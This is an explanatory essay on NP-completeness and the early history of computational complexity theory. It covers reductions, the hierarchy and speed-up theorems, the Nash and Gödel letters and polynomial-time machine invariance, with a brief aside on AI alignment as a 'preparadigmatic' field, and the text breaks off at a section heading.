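# NP-completeness and the founding of computational complexity theory

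## P, NP, reductions and the idea of an exemplar

NP-completeness is a property of certain computational problems, among them versions of timetabling, packing and map colouring. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method of finding one. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all the others. Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, and Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, independently discovered the property in 1971. A year later Richard Karp, at Berkeley, showed that a list of familiar problems had it. By 1979 other researchers, largely by imitating Karp, had brought the number of problems known to be NP-complete to about 300. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, took much of its present shape from this work.

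### Decision problems and polynomial time

A decision problem is a question with a yes or no answer for every input. One example is the 3-colouring problem for graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. The problem is whether one can give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Each graph is an instance of the problem. Exam timetabling has the same form: the exams are vertices, an edge links any two exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots.

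Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by the number of steps it takes on the worst input of length n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

Researchers had to learn to care about how long algorithms take. Karp told Papadimitriou, in the *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Richard Karp* (2012), that he got the idea of polynomial time from Jack Edmonds, a mathematician at the US National Bureau of Standards, during a one-day visit in the 1960s. In earlier work with his colleague Ray Miller, Karp had been content to prove that an algorithm for one of their problems would eventually stop. Others later showed that even the best algorithm for that problem needs an enormous number of steps.

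Polynomial and exponential running times differ greatly even for small inputs. At n = 60, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 216,000 of them, or about a fifth of a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, or about 36 years on the same machine. Trying every combination of sixty yes-or-no choices would take this long, even at one step per combination. On a machine a thousand times faster, the n³ algorithm could handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm could only go from n = 60 to about 70.

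Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "fast". In his official description of the P versus NP problem for *The Millennium Prize Problems* (edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles), Cook concedes that an algorithm with n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even at n = 10. Theorists accept such exceptions partly because the class P is the same across ordinary models of computer.

### Certificates and NP

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-colouring, but anyone can quickly check a proposed colouring by confirming that the two ends of every edge have different colours. For a graph with 60 vertices, this takes at most 1,770 comparisons. A valid colouring is a certificate, meaning a short proof that the answer is yes.

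NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time test R and a fixed power k such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some string y, of length at most |x|ᵏ, passes the test R(x, y). This definition guarantees short proofs only for yes answers. For example, nobody knows a general way to give short proofs that a graph has no 3-colouring.

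NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", which newcomers often misread as "not polynomial". In *The Importance of the P versus NP Question*, Cook uses the older wording, in which NP contains whatever a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept in polynomial time. A Turing machine is the abstract computer Alan Turing defined in 1936, and the nondeterministic version can be pictured as guessing a certificate and then checking it.

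Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem unaided can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the converse holds, so that whenever solutions to a problem can be checked quickly, one can also decide quickly whether a solution exists. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it either way. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for resolving the question.

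Problems in NP are sometimes later shown to be in P. One example is deciding whether a number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. This problem is in NP because such a divisor serves as a certificate. For 8,633, one certificate is 89, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. Whether the problem was also in P was unknown until 2002, when, as Johnson (2012) notes in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a number is prime. Their algorithm answers the yes-or-no question without producing a divisor, and there is no known polynomial-time method for finding divisors on an ordinary computer.

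### A reduction worked by hand

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The example below reduces 3-colouring to SAT, a problem about logical formulas.

The formulas here consist of clauses built from variables, each of which is true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of its literals is true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a formula true. 3SAT is the version in which each clause has three literals.

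The triangle is a graph with vertices A, B and C and an edge between each pair. Each combination of vertex and colour has one variable. A-red is true if A is red, A-green is true if A is green, and so on. With three colours, that makes 9 variables. Clauses over these variables then express the rules of colouring.

| Rule | Example of a clause | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every vertex has some colour | A-red or A-green or A-blue | 3 |
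| No vertex has two colours | not A-red or not A-green | 9 |
| No edge has the same colour at both ends | not A-red or not B-red | 9 |

The second rule needs nine clauses, one for each of three pairs of colours at each of three vertices. The third also needs nine, one for each of three colours on each of three edges. These bring the total to 21.

The two problems have the same answer. If A is red, B green and C blue, then A-red, B-green and C-blue are true, the other six variables are false, and all 21 clauses hold. Conversely, any choice of true and false values that satisfies the clauses gives a colouring. Exactly six of the 512 possible choices do so, one for each of the triangle's six colourings. Adding a fourth vertex with edges to the other three produces a graph with no 3-colouring, and the same recipe then gives 34 clauses in 12 variables, which no choice satisfies.

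(The nine clauses against double colours could go. A vertex with two colours marked true could keep either, and the yes or no would be the same. A reduction has to preserve only the answer.)

For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the recipe produces 3n variables and 4n + 3m clauses, so even a 60-vertex graph with every possible edge needs only 180 variables and 5,550 clauses. A program can write out the clauses in one pass over the vertices and edges, without looking for a colouring.

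A fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for 3-colouring, because one could translate any graph into a formula, run the SAT algorithm on it and report the answer. So 3-colouring is no harder than SAT, up to polynomial differences in running time. This does not show that 3-colouring is hard, because easy problems also translate into SAT. For example, nearly the same translation works for 2-colouring, which is easy because choosing a colour for one vertex forces the colours of its neighbours, and of theirs.

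Proving 3-colouring hard takes the opposite translation, from an arbitrary formula to a graph that has a 3-colouring exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast colouring algorithm would then solve SAT. This translation is harder to invent because a graph has no "or" or "not", so one must build small pieces of graph, called gadgets, that imitate them. It is easy to get the direction backwards, but translating 3-colouring into SAT shows only that 3-colouring is no harder than SAT.

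### NP-hard and NP-complete

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Proving the first problem NP-complete required an argument that covered all of NP, and Cook and Levin each gave one. Later proofs can be much shorter because reductions chain together. If A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. So to prove that a new problem in NP is NP-complete, one only has to reduce a known NP-complete problem to it.

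In his chapter for Carlson and colleagues, Cook identifies this step as the basic method of the subject and adds that if any NP-complete problem is in P, then P = NP. He concludes that searching for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem is probably a waste of time. The conclusion is only probable because an NP-completeness proof compares one problem with others and sets no absolute lower bound on the running time of any of them. Cook points out that no one has ruled out an algorithm for SAT whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

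The restriction to yes-or-no questions loses little, because a fast way to decide SAT also gives a fast way to find values that satisfy a formula. One can set the first variable to true, ask whether the remaining variables can still satisfy the formula, switch the first to false if they cannot, and then move on to the next variable. For a formula with 60 variables, this takes 61 questions, including an initial one to check that the formula can be satisfied at all.

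In their early papers, Karp wrote "polynomial complete" and Levin wrote "universal" for what is now called "NP-complete". "Reduction" also has a second meaning, in which an algorithm for A may call a subroutine for B many times. Johnson credits Karp's paper with separating the two meanings. Cook had stated his results in terms of subroutines, though his proofs needed only translations.

### Exemplars

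The definition of a reduction fits in one sentence, but it does not much help someone who has to find one. Having seen a few reductions helps more, because a trick such as using one variable for each combination of vertex and colour works for many problems besides colouring. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called solved problems that teach in this way "exemplars".

Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in 1962 with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, but he used it loosely; one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses. He reduced these to two main senses in a postscript dated 1969, which appeared with the second edition in 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that the members of a scientific community share, including theories, models and values. Kuhn proposed calling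 this a "disciplinary matrix". In the narrow sense, which he thought was deeper, a paradigm is a concrete solved problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. He renamed these paradigms "exemplars". Students meet exemplars in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, and working scientists meet more in journals. Kuhn's examples from physics include the inclined plane and the conical pendulum.

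Kuhn's argument for the importance of exemplars starts from students who say they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises. He thought students learn how to apply a theory by working through examples, whereas the usual view is that exercises merely give practice in applying a theory already learned. On his account, Newton's second law, f = ma, is only the sketch of a law. It becomes one equation for free fall, another for a pendulum and two more for a pair of coupled oscillators, and students have no rule for getting from the sketch to the version a new situation needs. The definition of a reduction is much like f = ma in this respect, although Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences and treated whether his theses extend to other fields as a separate question.

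"Preparadigmatic" comes from the same book. Kuhn wrote that several schools compete to dominate a field before it matures. Then a notable achievement reduces their number, usually to one, and the remaining researchers can take their foundations for granted and solve puzzles. The word now commonly describes a field whose researchers share no exemplars, methods or standards for what counts as a result. Many who use it leave out Kuhn's correction in the postscript, where he says that even the early schools have paradigms. In his revised view, a mature field has a more useful kind of paradigm, one that identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution and "guarantees that the truly clever practitioner will succeed". A mature community need not agree about everything. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all used the laws of chemical proportion that came with Dalton's atomic theory, but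 they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, call their own field preparadigmatic, and the recent literature gives them some support. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) examines three conceptions of alignment, allows that there are others, and recommends that authors state which system they want to align and by what measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up questions that Nora Ammann raised in a series of essays in 2023, such as what counts as evidence in the field and how to measure progress. The history of computation attracts these researchers because the right definition seems to have turned a vague subject into one where people could prove things. Alex Altair works on agent foundations, the part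 of alignment theory that seeks mathematical accounts of agents and their goals. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he argues that once theorists had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check it against the world. He says his own field is still looking for the right mathematical objects. An anonymous commenter on the piece replied that computation may be a one-off in how neatly it formalises, and that many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to formalise. This objection is fair, and Altair's analogy alone does not answer it.

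### Chronology

Johnson gives these dates for the main events.

- 1965: Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, in separate papers, identify the problems solvable in polynomial time as a class worth studying.
- 1971: Cook publishes the first NP-completeness proofs, including those for SAT and 3SAT; Levin reaches much the same results in Moscow.
- 1972: Karp presents his list of problems at a conference in Yorktown Heights, New York, in March; Levin submits his paper in June.
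- 1973–74: Levin's two-page paper appears in 1973, and in January 1974 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announces that "NP-complete" has won his poll on a name.
- 1979: Michael Garey and David Johnson publish *Computers and Intractability*, the guide to the theory with a long catalogue of NP-complete problems.

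## Complexity theory before 1971

Turing's work in 1936 separated the problems that some algorithm can solve from those that none can, but it did not distinguish a solvable problem that takes a second from one that takes longer than the age of the universe. In the 1960s a small group of researchers in the West began to measure this difference. Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, names Michael Rabin as one of the first to ask the general question of what it means for one function to be harder to compute than another.

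In a 1960 technical report for the Hebrew University, Rabin set out axioms that any reasonable measure of resource use, such as running time or memory, should satisfy. He proved that, under any such measure, a large enough increase in the resource limit always makes it possible to solve more decision problems, so solvable problems have no maximum difficulty.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made this result precise for running time. Their main breakthroughs began in November 1962, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2015), and they published their paper in 1965. Cook says that it was widely read and that its title gave the field its name.

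Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, considered machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. They chose Turing machines with several tapes because these resemble real computers more closely than Turing's original one-tape machine. For each time limit T, they defined a complexity class as the set of sequences for which a single machine can print the first n digits within T(n) steps, for every n. Multiplying the time limit by a constant leaves the class unchanged, because a machine that stores several symbols in each square of tape can do several steps' work in one. They also extended their main results to decision problems.

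### The hierarchy theorem

The central result of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 paper "On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms", now called the time hierarchy theorem, is that machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every real number.

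The proof needs a list of all the sequences in the class for a time limit T. A machine is a finite table of instructions, so one can list all machines, but no general method can pick out those that keep to the limit. Hartmanis and Stearns got round this by attaching a clock to each machine. If the machine ever overruns, the clocked version prints only zeros from then on. Every clocked machine keeps to the limit, and a machine that would have kept to it anyway prints the same sequence as before. The list of clocked machines therefore yields every sequence in the class and no others. Suppose that it begins like this:

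| Machine | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 1. Reversing each one gives a new sequence that starts 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from machine 1's sequence in the first digit, from machine 2's in the second, and so on. No machine can print it within the limit T, since every sequence that a machine can print within T is on the list. A machine with more time can print it by running the nth machine on the list until its nth digit appears, then printing the opposite, for each n in turn.

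The extra time is needed to imitate other machines. The imitator has a fixed number of tapes, while the machines on the list may have any number, and Hartmanis and Stearns could fit many tapes onto one only by squaring the running time. They therefore proved that a limit U allows sequences that a limit T does not if T(n)²/U(n) tends to zero as n grows, provided that a machine can keep count of both limits as it runs. For example, machines can produce some sequences in n⁵ steps but not in n², because n⁴/n⁵ tends to zero. Fortnow and Homer (2002), in *A Short History of Computational Complexity*, report that Hennie and Stearns soon reduced the slowdown from squaring to a logarithmic factor. With that improvement, a machine can do something in n³ steps that no machine can do in n².

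The same method proves that some decision problems need exponential time and are therefore outside P. This is an absolute lower bound, which an NP-completeness proof does not provide. However, these problems were constructed solely for the proof. Sipser (1992), in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question*, calls them artificial and says that they have no significance outside the theorem. Cook calls them "contrived" and gives the example of finding the first digit of machine x's output on input y after (|x| + |y|)² steps. No machine can always answer within that number of steps, but the question had not come up in practical work such as factory scheduling or circuit design. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer found the first natural problem with a comparable lower bound only in 1972.

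Hartmanis and Stearns could prove much less about familiar numbers. They showed that a machine can print the digits of any rational number at one digit per step, since the digits eventually repeat. For irrational algebraic numbers such as √2, they found a method that takes about n² steps to print n digits, but they could not show that √2 needs more than n steps. If all such numbers need more, then √2 is harder than certain transcendental numbers, which they thought would be strange. The question was still open when Cook wrote in 1983. They also proved that no procedure can decide whether a given sequence belongs to a given class, which ruled out a general test of difficulty.

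Sipser explains why simple diagonalization fails to produce a problem in NP that no polynomial-time machine solves. The problem would have to reverse the answer of each polynomial-time machine in turn, and its certificates would have to be checkable within one fixed power of n, say n⁵ steps. Some of the machines run for n⁶ steps or more, so the checker does not have time to simulate them.

### Blum's axioms and the speed-up theorem

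In 1967 Manuel Blum took up Rabin's axiomatic approach and developed a theory of complexity that did not depend on any particular machine or resource. It rests on two axioms. The first is that a program's complexity on an input is defined exactly when the program halts on that input. The second is that some procedure can decide, for any program, input and number m, whether the complexity equals m. Counting steps satisfies both, because one can run the program for m steps and check whether it halts at that point. A measure that assigns zero to every run that halts satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because a procedure that could decide whether the complexity was zero could also decide whether the program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

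Blum's best-known result from these axioms, the speed-up theorem, is that some decision problems have no best program. He proved that for any slowly growing function, such as the logarithm, there is a decision problem for which every program can be improved by that much: if one program solves it in t(n) steps, another solves it in about log t(n) steps on all sufficiently long inputs. Where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes about 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, though perhaps only on longer inputs, and the improvements never end. Fortnow and Homer point out that this is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, despite appearances, because the hierarchy theorem requires running times that a machine can keep count of, and the running times here need not be.

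There is no single answer to how long such a problem takes to solve. Blum's problem was also constructed for the proof, so it leaves open whether such problems arise in practice.

The axioms also allow too many different measures to settle how hard any particular problem is. One can take any measure that satisfies them, choose one program that always halts, and set the measure to zero for that program on every input. The altered measure still satisfies both axioms. If the chosen program solves 3-colouring by trying every combination of colours, then 3-colouring has zero complexity under the altered measure. The axioms alone therefore cannot be used to prove that 3-colouring is hard.

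### The letters of Nash and Gödel

In private letters of the 1950s, two mathematicians had asked about searches that people wanted to carry out. In January 1955 John Nash (1955), in letters collected as *John Nash on cryptography*, wrote to the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a cipher machine he had invented. He supposed that an enemy knows everything about a cipher except its key, a string of r binary digits. He argued that about r digits of enciphered message more or less determine the key, but the enemy still has to find it, and trying all 2ʳ keys soon becomes impractical as r grows.

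Nash proposed to classify ciphers by how fast the work of finding the key increases with its length, r. For weak ciphers, such as letter substitution, he thought the work might grow only as r² or r³. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers it grows exponentially. He could not prove this, and added, "Nor do I expect it to be proven". Johnson points out that the conjecture would imply that P and NP are different, because a key is a certificate that anyone can check against the messages. The NSA turned down the machine in March. It noted in an internal memo that the machine offered "only limited security", and Johnson reports that modern researchers have found it easy to break. This is little evidence against the conjecture, which did not depend on this one cipher.

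Kurt Gödel, famous for his incompleteness theorems of 1931, wrote to John von Neumann on 20 March 1956 (Sipser prints an English translation). He asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to n or even n², he thought the consequences would be enormous, because mathematicians could choose an n so large that longer proofs were of no interest and leave their yes-or-no questions to a machine.

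Nash expected exponential growth, but Gödel thought slow growth was quite possible. The only lower bound he knew was proportional to n. He also knew of number-theoretic problems in which a better method reduces the N steps of exhaustive search to log N or (log N)². For 2⁶⁰ candidates, that is 60 or 3,600 steps. He asked how much one could improve on exhaustive search for combinatorial problems in general, and for testing whether a number is prime.

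Both men saw the gap between exhaustive search and something much faster. Johnson notes that neither generalized from low powers, such as n² and n³, to polynomial time. They were interested in what might be practical, so low powers were the natural choice. But low powers are a poor basis for comparing problems. If translating one problem into another squares the length of an instance, an n² algorithm for the second problem gives an n⁴ algorithm for the first, which exceeds the original limit.

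The letters had no influence on the theory that followed. Von Neumann was dying of cancer, and Sipser says that nobody knows whether he replied to Gödel or thought about the question. Hartmanis published Gödel's letter in 1989. The NSA kept Nash's letters in a file of unsolicited correspondence and, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation, reviewed and declassified them in 2011. Karp told Papadimitriou that he first learned of the P versus NP question from Cook's paper.

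### Reducibility in logic

Later in the same letter, Gödel reported that Richard Friedberg had solved a problem posed by the logician Emil Post, in work done for an undergraduate thesis. The problem concerned reducibility, the other idea needed for NP-completeness, but Gödel did not connect it with his question about proofs.

Recursive function theory, the branch of logic that grew out of Turing's work, uses reductions to compare problems that no algorithm can solve. One such problem is the halting problem, deciding whether a given program ever stops. Another is deciding whether a given formula has a proof of any length. To reduce the second to the first, one writes a program that tries every string of symbols in turn and stops if it finds a proof of the formula, so the program halts exactly when a proof exists.

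The same translation works for every problem of the form "is there a y that passes the test R(x, y)?", provided an algorithm can carry out the test. The halting problem is therefore at least as hard as all of them, and in this sense logicians already had a complete problem for a class much larger than NP. NP contains only the problems of this form in which the length of y and the time for the test are both polynomial in the length of x. Post had asked whether any problem in the larger class is unsolvable yet easier than the halting problem, and Friedberg showed that some are.

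The reductions used in computability theory could not compare the difficulty of solvable problems, because they had no time limit. A reduction could solve the original instance and then output a fixed instance of the second problem with the same answer. By that standard, any two solvable problems are equally hard, provided each has at least one yes instance and one no instance.

In an introduction to his *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) recalls teaching recursive function theory at the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn in the late 1960s. While preparing from a textbook by Hartley Rogers, he was struck by how much the subject depended on reductions, and he wondered whether reductions under tighter limits could be as important in complexity theory. He did not pursue the idea at the time.

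### Combinatorial optimization

Karp says that, for him, Cook's paper brought together complexity theory and combinatorial optimization, the search for the best choice among a finite but usually enormous number of possibilities. He had followed complexity theory throughout the 1960s, partly through Rabin. When Rabin was visiting IBM's research centre, where Karp worked until 1968, the two lived in the same apartment complex and commuted together, so they could talk for more than an hour each day.

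The problems in this field came from practice. Karp worked on circuit design, on balancing assembly lines and, with Michael Held, on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Karp and Held's methods for finding such tours were for a time the best in the world, but the number of possibilities still grew very rapidly as cities were added. Other problems had turned out to be much easier. In 1953 von Neumann published an algorithm for the assignment problem, which asks how to match n people to n jobs as well as possible. He remarked that its number of steps was a moderate power of n, far below the n! possible assignments (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 people).

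Few researchers made such comparisons. A standard algorithm by Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson found the greatest flow that a network of pipes or cables can carry, but it could run for a very long time, and with irrational capacities it might never stop. Fulkerson knew this, but Karp told Papadimitriou that it had not occurred to him or Ford to look for a version with a good bound on the number of steps. Karp and Edmonds later independently found two such versions.

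Researchers could explain why a problem was easy by giving an efficient algorithm for it. They could not explain why nobody had found one for the travelling salesman problem, or tell whether its difficulty was related to that of scheduling. George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, came closest to a common account. Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities subject to linear constraints, and integer programming also requires those quantities to be whole numbers. Karp recalls Dantzig suggesting that integer programming could serve as a universal format for combinatorial optimization problems.

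The 3-colouring problem fits this format. Each combination of vertex and colour again has a variable, now equal to 0 or 1. The equation A-red + A-green + A-blue = 1 gives vertex A exactly one colour, and the inequality A-red + B-red ≤ 1 prevents two neighbours from both being red. If every problem in NP can be translated this efficiently, then integer programming is NP-hard. Cook later proved the corresponding statement for SAT. Dantzig's suggestion, as Karp reports it, included no definition of the class of problems and no limit on the computation a translation could take, so there was no exact statement to prove. It also gave no reason to suspect that a problem as specialised as colouring might be just as universal.

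## Why polynomial time does not depend on the machine

Dantzig's universal format set no limit on the work of translating one problem into another. Polynomial time provides such a limit. In the mid-1960s, Alan Cobham of IBM and Jack Edmonds independently argued that a problem is efficiently solvable when it has a polynomial-time algorithm, a judgement now known as the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. It owes much of its appeal to the mathematical fact that ordinary models of computer all solve the same problems in polynomial time.

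### Cobham's class

In a talk in Jerusalem in September 1964, Cobham asked whether multiplication is harder than addition. With the usual school methods, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits for addition and to the square of the number of digits for multiplication. Cobham wanted an answer that did not depend on a particular machine. In a passage that Sipser reprints, he observes that polynomials also bound the steps for division and square roots, and he proposes studying the class of all functions computable in a polynomial number of steps. He had tried to define the class for various kinds of machine and reports that "we seem always to end up with the same well-defined class of functions".

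Cobham also characterized the class without mentioning machines, and his definition, unlike Blum's axioms, picks out a single class. Bellantoni and Cook, in *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions*, describe it as the smallest class that contains certain initial functions and is closed under two operations. Composition feeds the output of one function into another. Bounded recursion on notation computes a function's value on a string of digits from its value on the same string without the last digit, so an n-digit input takes n rounds. The bound limits the length of the result, because otherwise a rule that doubled the length in every round would produce 2ⁿ digits, which no machine could write in polynomial time.

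### Edmonds's "good" algorithms

Edmonds needed to explain why his algorithm for maximum matching counted as a result, since exhaustive search already solves the problem. Suppose the vertices of a graph are people and an edge joins any two who are willing to share a room. The problem is to form as many pairs as possible with nobody in two pairs. Trying every set of edges always finds the answer, but 60 people can have up to 1,770 edges between them, which gives 2¹⁷⁷⁰ sets to try.

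Edmonds's method enlarges a matching one pair at a time. It looks for a path that joins two unmatched people and alternates between edges outside and inside the current matching. Swapping the two kinds of edge along the path adds a pair. Claude Berge had proved that a matching with no such path is as large as possible, but his search, which backtracked at dead ends, could take exponential time. Edmonds avoided the backtracking by growing trees of alternating paths and shrinking certain cycles of odd length to single vertices. For n people, he counted at most n trees, n branchings in each tree, n steps of tracing back for each branching, and work proportional to n at each step. The total is at most proportional to n⁴, which is about 13 million for 60 people.

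In the "Digression" section of *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, Edmonds calls an algorithm "good" if its difficulty grows "algebraically", meaning polynomially, with the size of the problem. He measures difficulty by the most work the algorithm needs on any problem of a given size. Because he considers how this grows as the size increases, making an algorithm artificially slow on small cases does not change whether it is good. In practice, he writes, the difference between algebraic and exponential growth often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite. Without defining a machine, he assumes that any algorithm is equivalent, in the work it requires as well as its answers, to one built from standard elementary steps. He compares this assumption to Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything that any procedure can.

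In a second paper of 1965, Edmonds described a "good characterization" of an answer by imagining a supervisor and an assistant. The assistant must bring back a solution together with information that lets the supervisor easily verify that no better solution exists. In matching, if everyone can be paired, a pairing proves it. If not, a theorem that W. T. Tutte published in 1947 guarantees a different proof, which is a set of k people whose removal leaves more than k separate groups with an odd number of members. Each odd group has at least one person left over who must pair with one of the k, and there are more odd groups than k people. For instance, if three people would each pair with Ann but not with one another, removing Ann leaves three groups of one.

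A good characterization provides short certificates for both yes and no answers, whereas NP requires them only for yes answers. A good characterization does not guarantee a good algorithm. Edmonds remarked that an assistant may have to "kill himself with work" to find the certificates.

### One tape and several

Edmonds's assumption about running time has been proved for Turing machines with different numbers of tapes. Recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, shows how much the number of tapes can affect the number of steps. A machine with two tapes can copy the input to its second tape, return one head to the start, and compare the two copies in opposite directions. This takes three passes, or about 3n steps. A machine with one tape can compare the first symbol with the last, go back for the second, and so on, which takes about n²/2 steps.

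Fred Hennie proved in 1965 that a one-tape machine needs at least quadratic time to recognize palindromes. The proof uses inputs made of a word w of m binary digits, then m zeros, then w reversed. Each time the head crosses a boundary among the zeros, it carries only the machine's internal state across. If two different words u and w produced the same list of states at successive crossings of the same boundary, the machine would also accept u followed by the zeros and w reversed, because each side of the tape would behave exactly as before. That string is not a palindrome, so the 2ᵐ words must produce 2ᵐ different lists at every boundary.

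There are too few short lists to cover all 2ᵐ words. A machine with 15 states has at most 2^(m/2) lists of length m/8 or less. Across all m boundaries, short lists can account for at most m × 2^(m/2) words, which is fewer than 2ᵐ once m is at least 5. Some word therefore makes the head cross every boundary more than m/8 times, for a total of more than m²/8 steps. With m = 1,000, the input has 3,000 symbols, and this machine needs more than 125,000 steps on some input, while the two-tape machine needs about 9,000.

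The slowdown is never much worse than squaring. To imitate a machine with k tapes, a one-tape machine proceeds as follows.

1. It uses a larger alphabet, so that each square can hold the k symbols from the corresponding squares of the original tapes, with marks to show where the k heads are.
2. For each step of the original machine, it sweeps across the used part of the tape and notes the k marked symbols.
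3. It looks up what the original machine would do, then sweeps back, changing the symbols and moving the marks.

After t steps, each original head is at most t squares from its starting point, so each sweep covers at most about 2t squares. Imitating t steps therefore takes at most a constant times t² steps. Hartmanis and Stearns used this quadratic bound to prove the hierarchy theorem.

### Random-access machines

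Algorithm designers usually count steps on a random-access machine, which resembles a real computer more closely than a Turing machine does. *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers* (2013) explains that Turing machines often give an inaccurate measure of the resources algorithms use in practice. A random-access machine has numbered registers, each holding a whole number, and can go straight to any register. A Turing machine has to move its head along the tape square by square to reach the data it needs.

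The comparison depends on how instructions are timed. Under the logarithmic cost measure, an instruction takes as many units of time as there are digits in the numbers and register addresses it handles. Suppose a random-access machine can add, subtract, compare and copy, and runs for t units. A Turing machine with several tapes can simulate it by keeping a list of register addresses and their contents. To read a register, the Turing machine scans the list for the address. To change one, it crosses out the old entry and adds a new one at the end. Every digit the random-access machine writes adds to its running time, so the list has at most a constant multiple of t symbols. There are at most t instructions, and each requires a scan, so the simulation takes about t² steps.

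Putting those tapes onto one tape by the general method squares the time again, to t⁴. With a more careful simulation, one tape can imitate a random-access machine with only a quadratic slowdown, a fact that Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026) use in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*. In the other direction, a random-access machine can imitate a Turing machine efficiently by using one register for each square of tape.

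If a random-access machine can multiply and every instruction counts as one step, however long the numbers, the machine is no longer equivalent to a Turing machine. Starting from 2 and squaring n times gives a number with 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. The random-access machine would do this in n steps, while a Turing machine would need exponential time just to write down the answer. Theorists therefore do not count such a machine as a reasonable model.

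### Closure under composition

A polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so none of these slowdowns takes a problem out of P, and reductions can be chained together for the same reason. Suppose a reduction from A to B takes n² steps on a random-access machine and an algorithm for B takes n³. The translated instance has at most about n² symbols, so solving it takes about (n²)³ = n⁶ steps. Moving the whole computation to a one-tape Turing machine by the crude method above could raise this to n²⁴, which is slow but still polynomial, so A is still in P.

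Other time limits do not survive both reductions and changes of machine. Linear time depends on the machine, as the palindrome example shows. The problems solvable in 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c, are the same on one tape as on several, because moving to one tape at most roughly squares the time, which only doubles c. But a reduction that squares the length of its input turns 2ⁿ into 2 to the power n², which exceeds 2ᶜⁿ for every c once n is large enough.

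Checking a certificate and carrying out a reduction both take polynomial time, so NP and NP-completeness do not depend on the machine either. Someone who proves a problem NP-complete can describe the reduction in ordinary prose, without saying which machine will run it.

Closure also explains why the definition admits absurd running times such as n¹⁰⁰. Any set of limits that includes n² and is closed under composition must also include n⁴, n⁸ and so on. In 1966 Rabin defended the definition on practical grounds. In a passage Sipser reprints, Rabin concedes that the line is vague and arbitrary, but points out that all existing algorithms took either up to about n⁴ steps or at least 2ⁿ. This pattern did not guarantee that algorithms yet to be discovered would follow it.

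Large constants raise a similar objection, because an algorithm that takes 10⁵⁰ × n steps is useless. But the constant depends on the machine as well as the problem. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine with a larger alphabet can do the work of several steps in one. A theory that ignores differences between machines therefore has to ignore constant factors too, although they still matter to people who run programs.

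Edmonds warned against applying the criterion rigidly, and cited the simplex method, Dantzig's algorithm for linear programming. It worked well, but nobody knew whether it was "good" in his sense. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs with n variables on which Dantzig's version takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. People kept using the simplex method because such inputs hardly ever arise in practice. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that linear programming is in P with another algorithm, which is usually slower than the simplex method on real problems. The thesis was therefore right about linear programming, but it is a poor guide for choosing between the two algorithms.

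### How the input is written

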